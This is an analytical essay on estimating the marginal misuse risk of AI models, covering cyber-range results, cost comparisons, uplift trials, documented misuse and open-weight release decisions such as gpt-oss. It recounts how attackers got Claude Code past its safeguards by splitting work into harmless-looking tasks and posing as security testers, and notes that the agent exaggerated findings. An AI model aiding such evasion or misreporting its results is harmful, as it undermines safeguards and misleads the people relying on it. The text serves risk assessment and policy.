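CAISI also counted only tasks that both models solved. It found that V4-Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model similar enough in ability and price to meet CAISI's criteria. In a 2025 evaluation, CAISI had found an American model 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* points out that this conclusion also rested on one small model, GPT-5-mini. Neither result supports a general claim about whether Chinese or American models are cheaper.

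The cost of a run depends heavily on how much text the agent rereads, because some hosts charge less for text they have recently processed and cached. At DeepSeek's May prices, 100 million input tokens to V4-Pro would have cost $174 if all were new and $1.45 if all were cached. UK AISI's estimate of $1.19 for a full run in July is close to the cached figure. An attacker whose host does not offer this discount could pay far more, so testers should report new input, cached input and output tokens separately. Readers can then apply current prices.

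### Two tests from November 2026

The testing company Vals AI compared a DeepSeek model with GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, an OpenAI model available only to approved users. In one simulated scenario, the agents had to enter a company's network through its public website, and in a harder one, they had to break into one company to reach another. OpenAI's model achieved about 81% of the objectives and DeepSeek's about 73%. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, relays these results from WIRED.

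These percentages are averages over the two scenarios, according to the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. In the harder scenario, OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 objectives (87%) and DeepSeek's achieved 21 (68%). If the average gives both scenarios equal weight, OpenAI's model scored about 75% in the easier one and DeepSeek's about 78%, so the 8-point gap is the average of a 19-point lead for OpenAI's model and a 3-point lead for DeepSeek's.

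The harder scenario is more informative about long attacks, but its evidence is limited. If all 31 objectives were independent, two equally capable models would show a gap this large by chance about 13% of the time. The objectives are probably not independent, since an agent that cannot get into the second company's network will miss every objective inside it. They also don't show how often either model finished the whole attack.

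An attempt with DeepSeek's model cost $2 to $3, and one with OpenAI's cost $17 to $46. For attacks that both can complete, DeepSeek's model is much cheaper. Without the rate of complete attacks, nobody can calculate the cost per success in the harder scenario.

On 23 November, the Israeli security company A Security published a test of seven models in which an open-weight model scored highest. The company ran the models in its own four-agent system against newly built web applications with 14 planted flaws in each lab, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3, also open-weight, and the closed-weight Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86% per run. Because no model could have trained on the new applications, memorised answers do not explain the result.

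In a lab with 14 flaws, 93% is 13 flaws and 86% is 12, so the leading models differ by one flaw and are close to the maximum score. Their ranking also depends on how flaws are counted across runs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did best in a typical run, but GLM-5.3 was the only model that found every flaw at least once in its three runs, so an attacker willing to run a model several times might prefer it.

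DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, GLM-5.3 cost $10.49, and the closed-weight models cost between $9.54 and $31.85. These figures exclude several parts of a full scan, including the initial search for leads. A Security used official token prices for GLM-5.3 and recorded spending for the others. These limitations could explain the small difference between GLM-5.3 and Gemini. They probably don't explain DeepSeek's cost advantage of more than ten to one over every other model, at least for this kind of task in this company's system.

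## How far test results carry over to real attacks

Anyone who puts the gap between two models' test scores into the formula for marginal risk assumes that the gap would be about the same in real attacks. Specialists in educational testing call the case for drawing such a conclusion from test scores a validity argument. It needs evidence for each assumption between the score and the conclusion, and a judgement about whether an error in that assumption would make the result too high or too low. For misuse testbeds, the main assumptions concern how realistic the targets are, whether attackers leave the agent to work alone, and which model they choose. Records of real misuse offer a partial check on all three.

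### Zero Energy and the realism objection

A common objection to cyber ranges is that they are too easy. UK AISI describes its earlier ranges as chains of flaws arranged by experts, in which the attacker starts with access to the network. A route to the goal therefore always exists. Nobody defends the network, so an agent loses nothing by setting off alarms. A score from such a range probably overstates the risk to a well-run company.

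AISI built Zero Energy partly to remove this help. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the work took five months and that the institute predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security reports that the simulated network has three separate Active Directory forests (groups of Windows accounts and computers under common administration), one each for corporate work, management and research. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, administrators have a dedicated workstation, and security software runs on individual machines. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design.

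The agent starts on its own machine, connected to the network but without login details. It is given only an objective, which is to take administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section and prove it by recovering the hash (a scrambled form) of the main administrator's password.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
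| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI says the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in any of its earlier ranges.

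These results are strong evidence against one version of the realism objection, that agents succeed only because a designer has left them a path. They are weaker evidence of how often agents would succeed on other networks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 74% to 100% for its success rate on this one network. Even if AISI had picked the network at random from all hardened networks, one success out of one would be consistent with the model being able to break into anything from 2.5% to 100% of them.

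Zero Energy also differed from a real company in ways that push the estimate in different directions.

| Condition in the test | Likely effect on the estimate of risk |
|---|---|
| No security team, and no human or AI response to the attack | Overstates it |
| A router fault that let agents reach protected systems early | Overstates it for attackers who start outside the network |
| Credential Guard, which isolates login secrets in Windows, switched off | Overstates it |
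| Security updates from before September 2026 | Overstates it slightly, though many companies are slow to update |
| No cloud services, real users or neglected old systems | Unclear, because old systems and careless users help attackers |
| The model's cyber safeguards disabled | Overstates what an ordinary customer could do |
| No internet access | Probably understates it, because attackers can look things up and download tools |
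| No human help, and room for a better scaffold or a bigger budget | Understates it |

The router fault affects the result most directly. AISI had meant the agents to break into the outward-facing machines first, but the fault let them make their connections appear to come from inside the network. They could then immediately reach internal services and the servers that control Windows accounts. AISI calls this starting position "assumed compromise". The test therefore shows what the models can do once inside a network, but not whether they could have got in. The fault matters little when assessing the threat from a criminal who has already got inside by other means. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

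Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, but that this success did not extend to "fully hardened" ones. This finding and AISI's can both be right, even though they seem to conflict, because "hardened" has no standard meaning. Testers should list which protections were switched on, as AISI did, so that readers can compare the targets.

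According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, does not regard the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and he thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. This seems reasonable, since the same score can overstate the danger to a bank with a good security team and understate it for a small firm that has none.

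AISI ran only closed-weight models on Zero Energy. Haigh expects open-weight models to reach comparable cyber ability during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. That forecast calls for caution because AISI warned that its lag estimates do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps in ability.

### What defenders would change

An exercise by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, shows how much defenders vary. Its red team attacked two critical infrastructure organisations at the same time with the same methods. According to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), staff at one organisation spotted the first malicious program and disconnected infected computers within 20 minutes, and once within 2. Staff at the other never reacted, and the red team read their email to find out whether they suspected anything. The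 red team eventually took control of the whole Windows domain at both organisations. At one, it had got in through a web application that still used default passwords, and later found other passwords stored as plain text.

The attackers in the exercise were people, so it does not measure what an agent could do. It does show that the lack of a security team in Zero Energy would matter a great deal at some organisations and hardly at all at others.

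Defenders can also change how two models compare. Suppose a security team has a 10% chance each hour of spotting and removing an agent. An agent that needs 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra, would finish unnoticed about 20% of the time. An agent that needs 42.6 hours, like GPT-6 Astra, would do so about 1% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra would therefore be far more useful to a criminal, even though the two models have the same success rate in the undefended range. The calculation is crude, partly because an agent spends some of its time analysing data on its own machine, where the defenders cannot see it.

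In other comparisons, testing without defenders could exaggerate the gap between models. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's average success rate at finding and exploiting flaws was 100%, against 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two scored almost the same at evading detection (52% and 51%). A range without defenders measures only the skills that improved, because evading detection doesn't affect the score.

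In *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, Alias Robotics, a company that develops security agents, claims that active defence reduced attackers' success to between 0% and 55%. An automated defender closed ports and changed rules during the attack. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and the wide range suggests that the effect depends heavily on the setup.

Testers who cannot afford a full defending team could record every alert that ordinary monitoring software would raise. Without new runs, they could then recalculate each model's success rate as if each run had ended at the first, fifth or twentieth alert. This would probably underestimate the agents, because an agent that knew alarms mattered might work more quietly. Telling the agents about the monitoring in a second set of runs would show how much they can adapt.

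### People working with agents

Testbeds usually test an agent working alone, but a real attacker can correct its mistakes, supply missing information or take over a step. Leaving the attacker out therefore tends to understate the risk, perhaps most for weaker models.

In the earlier example of a 32-step attack, an agent with a 95% chance of completing each step has a 19% chance of finishing, and an agent with a 99% chance per step has a 72% chance. If a person can help each agent recover from half of its failures, the chances per step rise to 97.5% and 99.5%, and the chances of finishing rise to 44% and 85%. The weaker agent's success rate more than doubles, and the gap between the two shrinks from 53 percentage points to 41. A model like GLM-5.2, which stalls partway through a long attack, could be considerably more useful to a competent hacker than you would expect from its solo score.

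An uplift trial directly measures how access to a model affects people's performance. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, give everyone the same tasks, and compare how many in each group succeed. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or more motivated.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The tasks stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had a fully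 equipped laboratory but no protocols or teacher. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Too few people in either group succeeded for this to show that the models were useless. By Newcombe's method, the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of 10 percentage points to a rise of 7, and a rise of 7 would roughly double the success rate.

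Hong and colleagues planned their trial for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Their other measures suggest a modest benefit. On the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the group with AI models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. They also did better on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it carries less weight than a result on the main measure would have.

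UK AISI's trial of written virology protocols, by contrast, found a large benefit. The two trials used different tasks and participants, so their results can't be compared precisely, but the difference is consistent with the view that a model helps more with writing a plan than with carrying it out by hand. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

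For biology, a test of a model's knowledge probably overstates how much the model would help a novice in the laboratory. The trial could still understate what newer models would do, because the models it tested are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues say their estimate may not be suitable as a worst case. The trial also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the tasks into a single project, all of which would make the real job harder.

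The biology result does not apply directly to cyber attacks, because a novice hacker can hand an agent the practical work as well as the planning, while a chatbot cannot do lab work. A cyber trial would need at least three conditions: people alone, people with an agent, and the agent alone. The difference between the last two would show how much a human partner adds to an ordinary testbed score.

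Such trials are too expensive to repeat for every release. If 30% of participants succeeded with the best open-weight model and 45% with a new one, researchers would need about 160 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each group would be larger than the whole biology trial.

The fullest hints in AgentCyberRange are a cheaper way to approximate the help of a partner who knows where the weaknesses are. Many attackers would not know this, so the hints give an agent more help than those attackers could.

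### Which model attackers would choose

The best available model is not necessarily the one that attackers will use. They may prefer one that is cheap, private and good enough. How much they lose by settling for it depends on what a successful attack is worth:

**Value of the better model per attempt = (difference in success rates) × (value of a success) − (extra cost)**

In the invented example of the five criminals, the open-weight model succeeded 45% of the time and the closed model without safeguards 70%. If each success earns them $200,000, the closed model is worth $50,000 more per attempt on average, before its extra cost. A difference of a few hundred dollars in token prices would not change their choice. They would stay with the open-weight model only if they thought the closed model's safeguards were too hard to get past, or considered the risk of exposure worse than losing $50,000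 per attempt.

Price matters much more in mass fraud. Suppose a successful attempt earns $100 and a better model raises the success rate from 1% to 1.5%. The criminal then earns an average of 50 cents more per attempt with the better model. If that model also costs a dollar more per attempt, the criminal makes more money with the cheaper one, despite its lower test score.

A less capable model may also be enough for an attacker because many targets are poorly secured. Exploiting default or plain-text passwords does not require the research that the Astra models did in Zero Energy. If both models can exploit such mistakes, the stronger one's advantage on a hardened network makes little difference to the number of successful attacks.

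People may also choose a model for privacy and to avoid refusals, as Hugging Face's staff did when they used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on their company. A criminal has even stronger reasons to avoid a provider that can read the conversation.

Even people with free access to the best models may use them badly or hardly at all. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants used anywhere from almost no tokens to 1.4 million over eight weeks, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image. Heavier users did no better on the cell-culture task. Professional criminals are probably more persistent than students in a trial, but an expert operating a testbed still has skills that many attackers lack.

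Assuming that all attackers switch immediately to the best model tends to overstate the harm from a new closed-weight model, but it can understate the harm from an open-weight release. If attackers avoid the best closed model for fear of being identified, using that model as the baseline can show no added risk even though the release gives them a better model than the one they use now.

### Comparing predictions with documented misuse

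In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. A small number of the attacks succeeded. The group got past the safeguards by dividing the work into tasks that looked harmless and by posing as security testers. The agent sometimes exaggerated its findings or reported login details that did not work.

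Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025, but the first model to complete UK AISI's range The Last Ones was Claude Mythos Preview, as UK AISI reported in April 2026. Someone who counted only complete attacks by agents working alone would therefore have expected no successes from the models of 2025. That would have understated the risk, because the attackers combined the agent's partial ability with their own skill. A safeguard test made up of plainly malicious requests could also have understated it, because the attackers knew how to disguise what they wanted.

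The unreliable login details show how a test could instead overstate an agent's ability if its scorer accepted the agent's own account of its success. This is another reason for the automatic checks that ExploitBench and AgentCyberRange use.

The accidental break-ins of 2026 are useful evidence too. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion, which suggests that a test range without defenders is sometimes realistic. However, researchers cannot use these cases to estimate how often real attacks succeed, because the models did not target a representative sample of companies.

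Some other public cases have even less detail. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* mentions that Google disrupted the first campaign to use an AI-developed zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw that has no fix yet). This fits the progress that testbeds have measured in exploit writing. Engadget attributes an outage of several days at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to an AI-powered hack, without naming a model. Neither account shows how many similar attempts failed, or whether the attackers could have done the same with an older model, which is the comparison needed to assess marginal risk.

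Closed-weight providers can report only the misuse that passes through their own servers. Suppose criminals run 200 AI-assisted campaigns in a year, half with closed-weight models and half with open-weight ones, and closed-weight providers detect and publish a fifth of those on their own services. The public record would contain 20 closed-weight cases and no open-weight ones, and the providers' reports would not change if open-weight campaigns rose to 1,000. A short list of open-weight cases is therefore weak evidence that such misuse is rare.

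Victims see attacks made with both kinds of model but have trouble telling which kind was used. A 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, asked about attacks on the computers that run industrial equipment. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) reports that 58% of respondents had seen malware that adapts to avoid detection, and 39% had seen automated scanning and exploitation of devices exposed to the internet. Attackers got in largely the same ways as a year earlier, but their attacks had become faster, more numerous and harder to notice.

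This is consistent with attackers using AI to do familiar things more efficiently, but it can't show how much of the change AI caused. Ordinary scripts can also scan the internet. Only 18% of respondents were very confident that their tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack, so some may have blamed AI for conventional attacks or missed AI-enabled ones.

Better evidence on open-weight misuse would have to come from places where the model leaves a trace. Companies that host open-weight models could publish counts of the abuse they find, police could report which models they recover from seized computers, and researchers could set up decoy systems that record how intruders behave. A decoy might reveal that an intruder is an AI agent, for instance if the intruder follows instructions hidden in a file. Identifying which model the agent uses would be harder, especially if someone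 has retrained it.

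## Using the comparison to judge a release

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights has to decide from test scores whether to release them. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 is an unusually well-documented example, because OpenAI published its method and results along with the weights, and METR later described its part in reviewing them.

### What OpenAI tested

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI fine-tuned its own model, gpt-oss, for harm because an attacker can remove a model's refusals. Other developers had mostly reported how often their open-weight models refused dangerous requests. On a set of written questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the version fine-tuned for biology scored above the experts' baseline of about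 20%.

The researchers tested the larger of the two gpt-oss models and made one version for biology and another for cyber attacks. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. They never released the modified weights.

For biology, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with a version of its closed-weight o3 that did not refuse. This version represented the most an attacker could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts.

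| Biology test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical ("tacit") knowledge | 80% | 1 point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Written questions about biological threats | About 20% | Lower | Within noise of all three |
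| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Lower | Significantly higher |
| Average of four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | – | Similar | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |

Fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the best open-weight model on these tests, but usually by a small margin. On most of them, at least one other open-weight model scored the same or nearly the same as the ordinary version of gpt-oss without web browsing.

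The one-point lead over o3 means very little. Zhang puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind o3 on practical knowledge, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also ranks o3 first. The paper's results are for a near-final version of gpt-oss and the model card's are for the released one, which may explain the difference.

In cyber security, fine-tuning achieved little. The cyber version scored 3 percentage points below o3 on professional-level hacking puzzles, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, every model failed unless the testers gave it hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of the software, but would probably be noticed on a live network.

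The agents mostly failed because they managed their time badly, struggled with tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon. These general weaknesses had little to do with security knowledge, and a better scaffold might reduce them, so the result is weaker evidence of what the same weights could do with later software.

### From the scores to the decision

OpenAI used the comparison with o3 to judge absolute danger and the comparison with open-weight models to judge marginal risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, defines a "High" level of capability. In biology, a model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so a model weaker than o3 should be below it too. As for marginal risk, publishing gpt-oss would add little if attackers could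 already download a model nearly as capable.

The argument from o3 is weak in biology because o3 was close to OpenAI's High threshold. METR (2025) notes that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all but one of OpenAI's four biology tests, ProtocolQA. When METR asked for clear criteria for the High level, OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds internally, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Readers therefore have to take OpenAI's word that o3, and by extension gpt-oss, was below High.

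A score below o3's is also less reassuring for a model that anyone can download. Tse and colleagues argue that the danger threshold should be set at a lower level of capability for open-weight models than for closed-weight ones, because developers cannot monitor or restrict how open-weight models are used. This seems right. If the High level is where a closed-weight model starts to need extra safeguards, the limit should be lower for a model whose safeguards users can remove.

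The argument about marginal risk is stronger, at least in biology. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models or give them the same tools, although it included one DeepSeek-based product with web browsing. The rivals would probably have scored higher with the same treatment, so the comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added. This makes the decision to release it easier to defend.

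For cyber attacks, however, the study compared gpt-oss only with o3. It did not measure how much gpt-oss added to the cyber abilities of models that attackers could already download, so the case for release rested on the low scores themselves.

Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to run, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. According to OpenAI, the larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics card, and the smaller one needs as little as 16 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are several times larger, so gpt-oss may have added more to what a lone attacker with one card can do than its scores suggest.

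OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. It did not ask them to repeat the experiments because, it says, the fine-tuning took a lot of resources. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR made 17 of the 22 and counts 8 of those as implemented. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR also points out that OpenAI's threat model left out better-resourced groups, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and publishes the result.

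Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI's decision to release the model was "based on a moving target" and made without external oversight. METR's review improved the experiments, but nobody outside OpenAI could have stopped the release. Even so, OpenAI did more than its rivals. Petropoulos and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks, without comparable evaluations.

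### How the baseline moved

The baseline changed while OpenAI was testing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than an unmodified R1-0528. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI found that they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Part of the case for release therefore depended on models that two Chinese companies had released a few weeks earlier.

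It has moved much further since then. In August 2025, no model in OpenAI's study could complete a simulated network attack without hints. By the following summer, Kimi K3 had completed The Last Ones once, and GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits. The tests differ, so these results do not measure the change exactly. There is less public evidence for biology.

A developer that repeated OpenAI's comparison today could therefore publish a model far more capable than gpt-oss and still report that it added little.

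### The rising baseline

Suppose the best open-weight model gives the five criminals from the earlier example a 30% chance of success. Five developers then publish new models, one after another. Each follows the same rule, which allows a release if the new model raises the chance of success by less than 5 percentage points over the best model already public.

| Release (invented figures) | Success rate | Added to the previous best | Added since the start |
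|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | – | – |
| A | 34% | 4 points | 4 points |
| B | 38% | 4 points | 8 points |
| C | 42% | 4 points | 12 points |
| D | 46% | 4 points | 16 points |
| E | 50% | 4 points | 20 points |

All five releases pass. With 100 attempts a year and $200,000 of harm per success, each release adds $800,000 of harm a year, and together they add $4 million. Critics of judging releases by marginal risk object that nobody is responsible for the $4 million. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI also warned that a series of open-weight releases could reach dangerous levels without a clear jump at any one release, and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

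Small increases are also hard to detect. Testers would need about 2,100 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 30% and 34%, but fewer than 100 runs of each to detect the difference between 30% and 50%. A developer with an ordinary budget would probably find that its model was "within noise" of the previous best, and five such findings in a row could hide a rise from 30% to 50%.

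Defenders of release reply that withholding a model prevents little if an equally capable one is already public. Suppose a sixth developer wants to publish model F, which has a success rate of 46%, after E. Attackers already have E, so on this measure F adds nothing, and blocking it would deprive legitimate users of a model without making anyone safer.

The reply is weaker when the equal model is expected but not yet published. If the developer of C withholds it and a rival publishes an equivalent three months later, the delay prevents about $200,000 of harm. That is a quarter of C's annual figure, and far less than a critic might claim for blocking C. Publishing C could also help rivals build their own models sooner, in which case withholding it would prevent more harm.

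Three remedies could limit the total rise. The table shows how each would apply to these releases, assuming the developers of C, D and E ignore the rules and publish before F is ready.

| Rule | Releases it would forbid | Treatment of F |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 points above the best public model | None | Allows it |
| Fixed baseline: no more than 10 points above the starting point | C, D and E | Forbids it, although attackers already have E |
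| Absolute threshold: a success rate of no more than 40% | C, D and E | Forbids it, although attackers already have E |
| Cumulative account: 10 points for all releases together | C, D and E | Allows it, because it adds nothing |

A fixed baseline makes the total rise easier to see and measure. But somebody has to choose the starting date, and the comparison becomes less useful as the old model drops out of use.

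**An absolute threshold** does not need a starting date. In this example, a 40% threshold has the same effect as the fixed baseline, which allows 10 points above 30%. But setting the threshold requires a judgement about how much harm society can tolerate. Tse and colleagues argue that this depends on society's defences, so the same model can be acceptable in one year and not in another. If better security halved every model's success rate, C would fall to 21% and its developer could publish it. The disadvantage is that a threshold is only as credible as the evidence behind it, and outsiders could not examine OpenAI's evidence.

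**A cumulative account** counts against each release only what it adds, and keeps a running total. This total equals the gap between the current best model and the starting point, so the account contains the same information as a fixed baseline without penalising F. However, someone has to maintain it, and developers might rush to publish before the total reaches the allowed limit.

None of these rules binds a developer that refuses to take part. For a single company, the most practical approach is probably to publish an absolute threshold and report two gaps, one from the current best open-weight model to show what the release adds, and one from a model at least a year old to show how far the whole field has moved.

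### How rules and frameworks use the comparison

The second draft of NIST's voluntary guidelines, NIST AI 800-1, from January 2025, limits its scope to "the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces". It warns that attackers may already have tools that suit them better than a language model, and that controls on dangerous materials may matter more than the model. NIST does not appear to have finalized the draft. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists the end of the consultation in March 2025 as the latest event.

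The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is also voluntary, but it is meant to help developers comply with a binding law, the AI Act. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that the final version, from July 2025, advises developers of both open-weight and closed-weight models to adopt core safety measures before release, and notes that monitoring is difficult once weights are public. Tse and colleagues add that it requires developers of openly licensed models with systemic risk to evaluate them, test them adversarially and report serious incidents. Anyone who significantly changes a model's capabilities or risks by modifying it can take on a developer's duties.

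The Code also uses comparisons to reduce some duties. A developer can avoid outside evaluation of a risk if its model is as safe as, or safer than, a suitable reference model. It is also exempt from the commitment to protect a model's weights from theft if a more capable model is already available to download. This exemption makes sense for an individual model, but each stronger open-weight release raises the baseline and extends the exemption to more models.

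The version of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI applied to gpt-oss combines the two approaches. High is an absolute level, but its definition refers to how much a model increases existing risks. OpenAI also says the final decision is a holistic judgement, so test scores alone do not determine it.

The framework by Tse and colleagues, published in November 2026, sorts releases by comparing them with the closed-weight frontier.

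| Open-weight model's capability | Recommended scrutiny |
|---|---|
| Above the closed-weight frontier | The most intensive evaluation, outside audits and continuous monitoring |
| Equal to it | Standardised evaluation and shared safety guidance |
| Well below it | Simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community and industry |

These tiers use the wrong baseline for judging what a release adds. An open-weight model could be well below the closed frontier and still be far better than anything attackers can already download, so it would get light scrutiny when its release mattered most. The framework partly makes up for this by recommending that models also be compared with existing tools, suspending any release that crosses an absolute "red line", and having developers periodically review cumulative trends.

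Other developers have been less consistent. Özcan and colleagues report that in 2025 Meta published its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. They point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

### What the comparison leaves out

A marginal-risk score does not measure the benefits of a release. Defenders can run an open-weight model on their own computers and adapt it to their own systems. Safety researchers can study its internal workings, which they cannot do through an ordinary interface. Clinics with poor internet access or confidential records may have few alternatives to such a model. The larger gpt-oss model nearly matched o3 on a health benchmark, and OpenAI said open-weight models might be especially useful in global health.

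These benefits are difficult to measure. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models, so they relied on related evidence, such as an estimate that open-source software contributes about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. A fair comparison also measures benefits against the same baseline as harms, a world that already has open-weight models. If attackers gain nothing from F because they already have E, most legitimate users probably gain little from F either.

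Releasing weights is also irreversible, so a mistake costs more than it would with a closed-weight model that had the same test scores. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the testers have missed something and that the model will add $50 million of harm a year. If the model is closed-weight and the developer notices and withdraws it after a month, the expected cost of the mistake is about $400,000. If the weights are public and attackers use them for two years before something better replaces them, the expected cost is $10 million.

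Scaffolds will also improve during those two years, so attackers may get more capability from the weights than the testers could. This is a reason to test with the best available scaffold and leave a margin of safety.

The comparison also leaves out the value of preparation time. Open-weight models have recently been about 4 to 7 months behind closed-weight ones on UK AISI's cyber tests. Defenders can use this period to fix the flaws that the first capable models find. Suppose they secure 10% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. Of the systems vulnerable at the start, about 66% would still be vulnerable after 4 months and about 48% after 7. Attackers using a model released at 4 months instead of 7 would therefore find over a third more vulnerable systems.

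This time is useful only if defenders can use the closed-weight models, or at least learn what those models have found. Programmes such as Project Glasswing give some defenders access, but many small companies take months to install even ordinary updates. A longer lag only delays the danger for organisations that never install them.

### Tiered release and the case for open weights

A developer can choose an option between publishing the weights immediately and keeping them private permanently. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered approach, in which developers open a model only as far as credible evidence shows that its risks are manageable. More capable models would face stricter conditions, and the weights of some might be available only to verified users for approved purposes.

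Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access, offered the model through its own interface, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. UK AISI supports staged releases because developers can monitor use at each stage. It also considers audits with full access to the model and the removal of harmful material from training data the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open weights.

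Removing such material changes the model instead of restricting access to it. In research by UK AISI and its partners, removal was more than ten times as effective as post-training safeguards at resisting harmful fine-tuning. But it may have to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss, and the model still performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Attackers can also supply the missing information through documents or web searches.

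The case against tiers is partly practical, because one approved user can leak the weights, and after that the restrictions protect nobody. Someone also has to decide who counts as a legitimate user, and large institutions in rich countries would probably qualify more easily than independent researchers or small companies elsewhere. Supporters of open weights value them partly because nobody has to ask a company or government for permission, and a tiered system would give companies or governments back some control over access.

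They can also point out that the worst predictions have not yet come true. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they warn against treating this as evidence of safety. Both points are reasonable. The models of 2025 were much weaker than those of late 2026, so their record is limited evidence about the newer ones.

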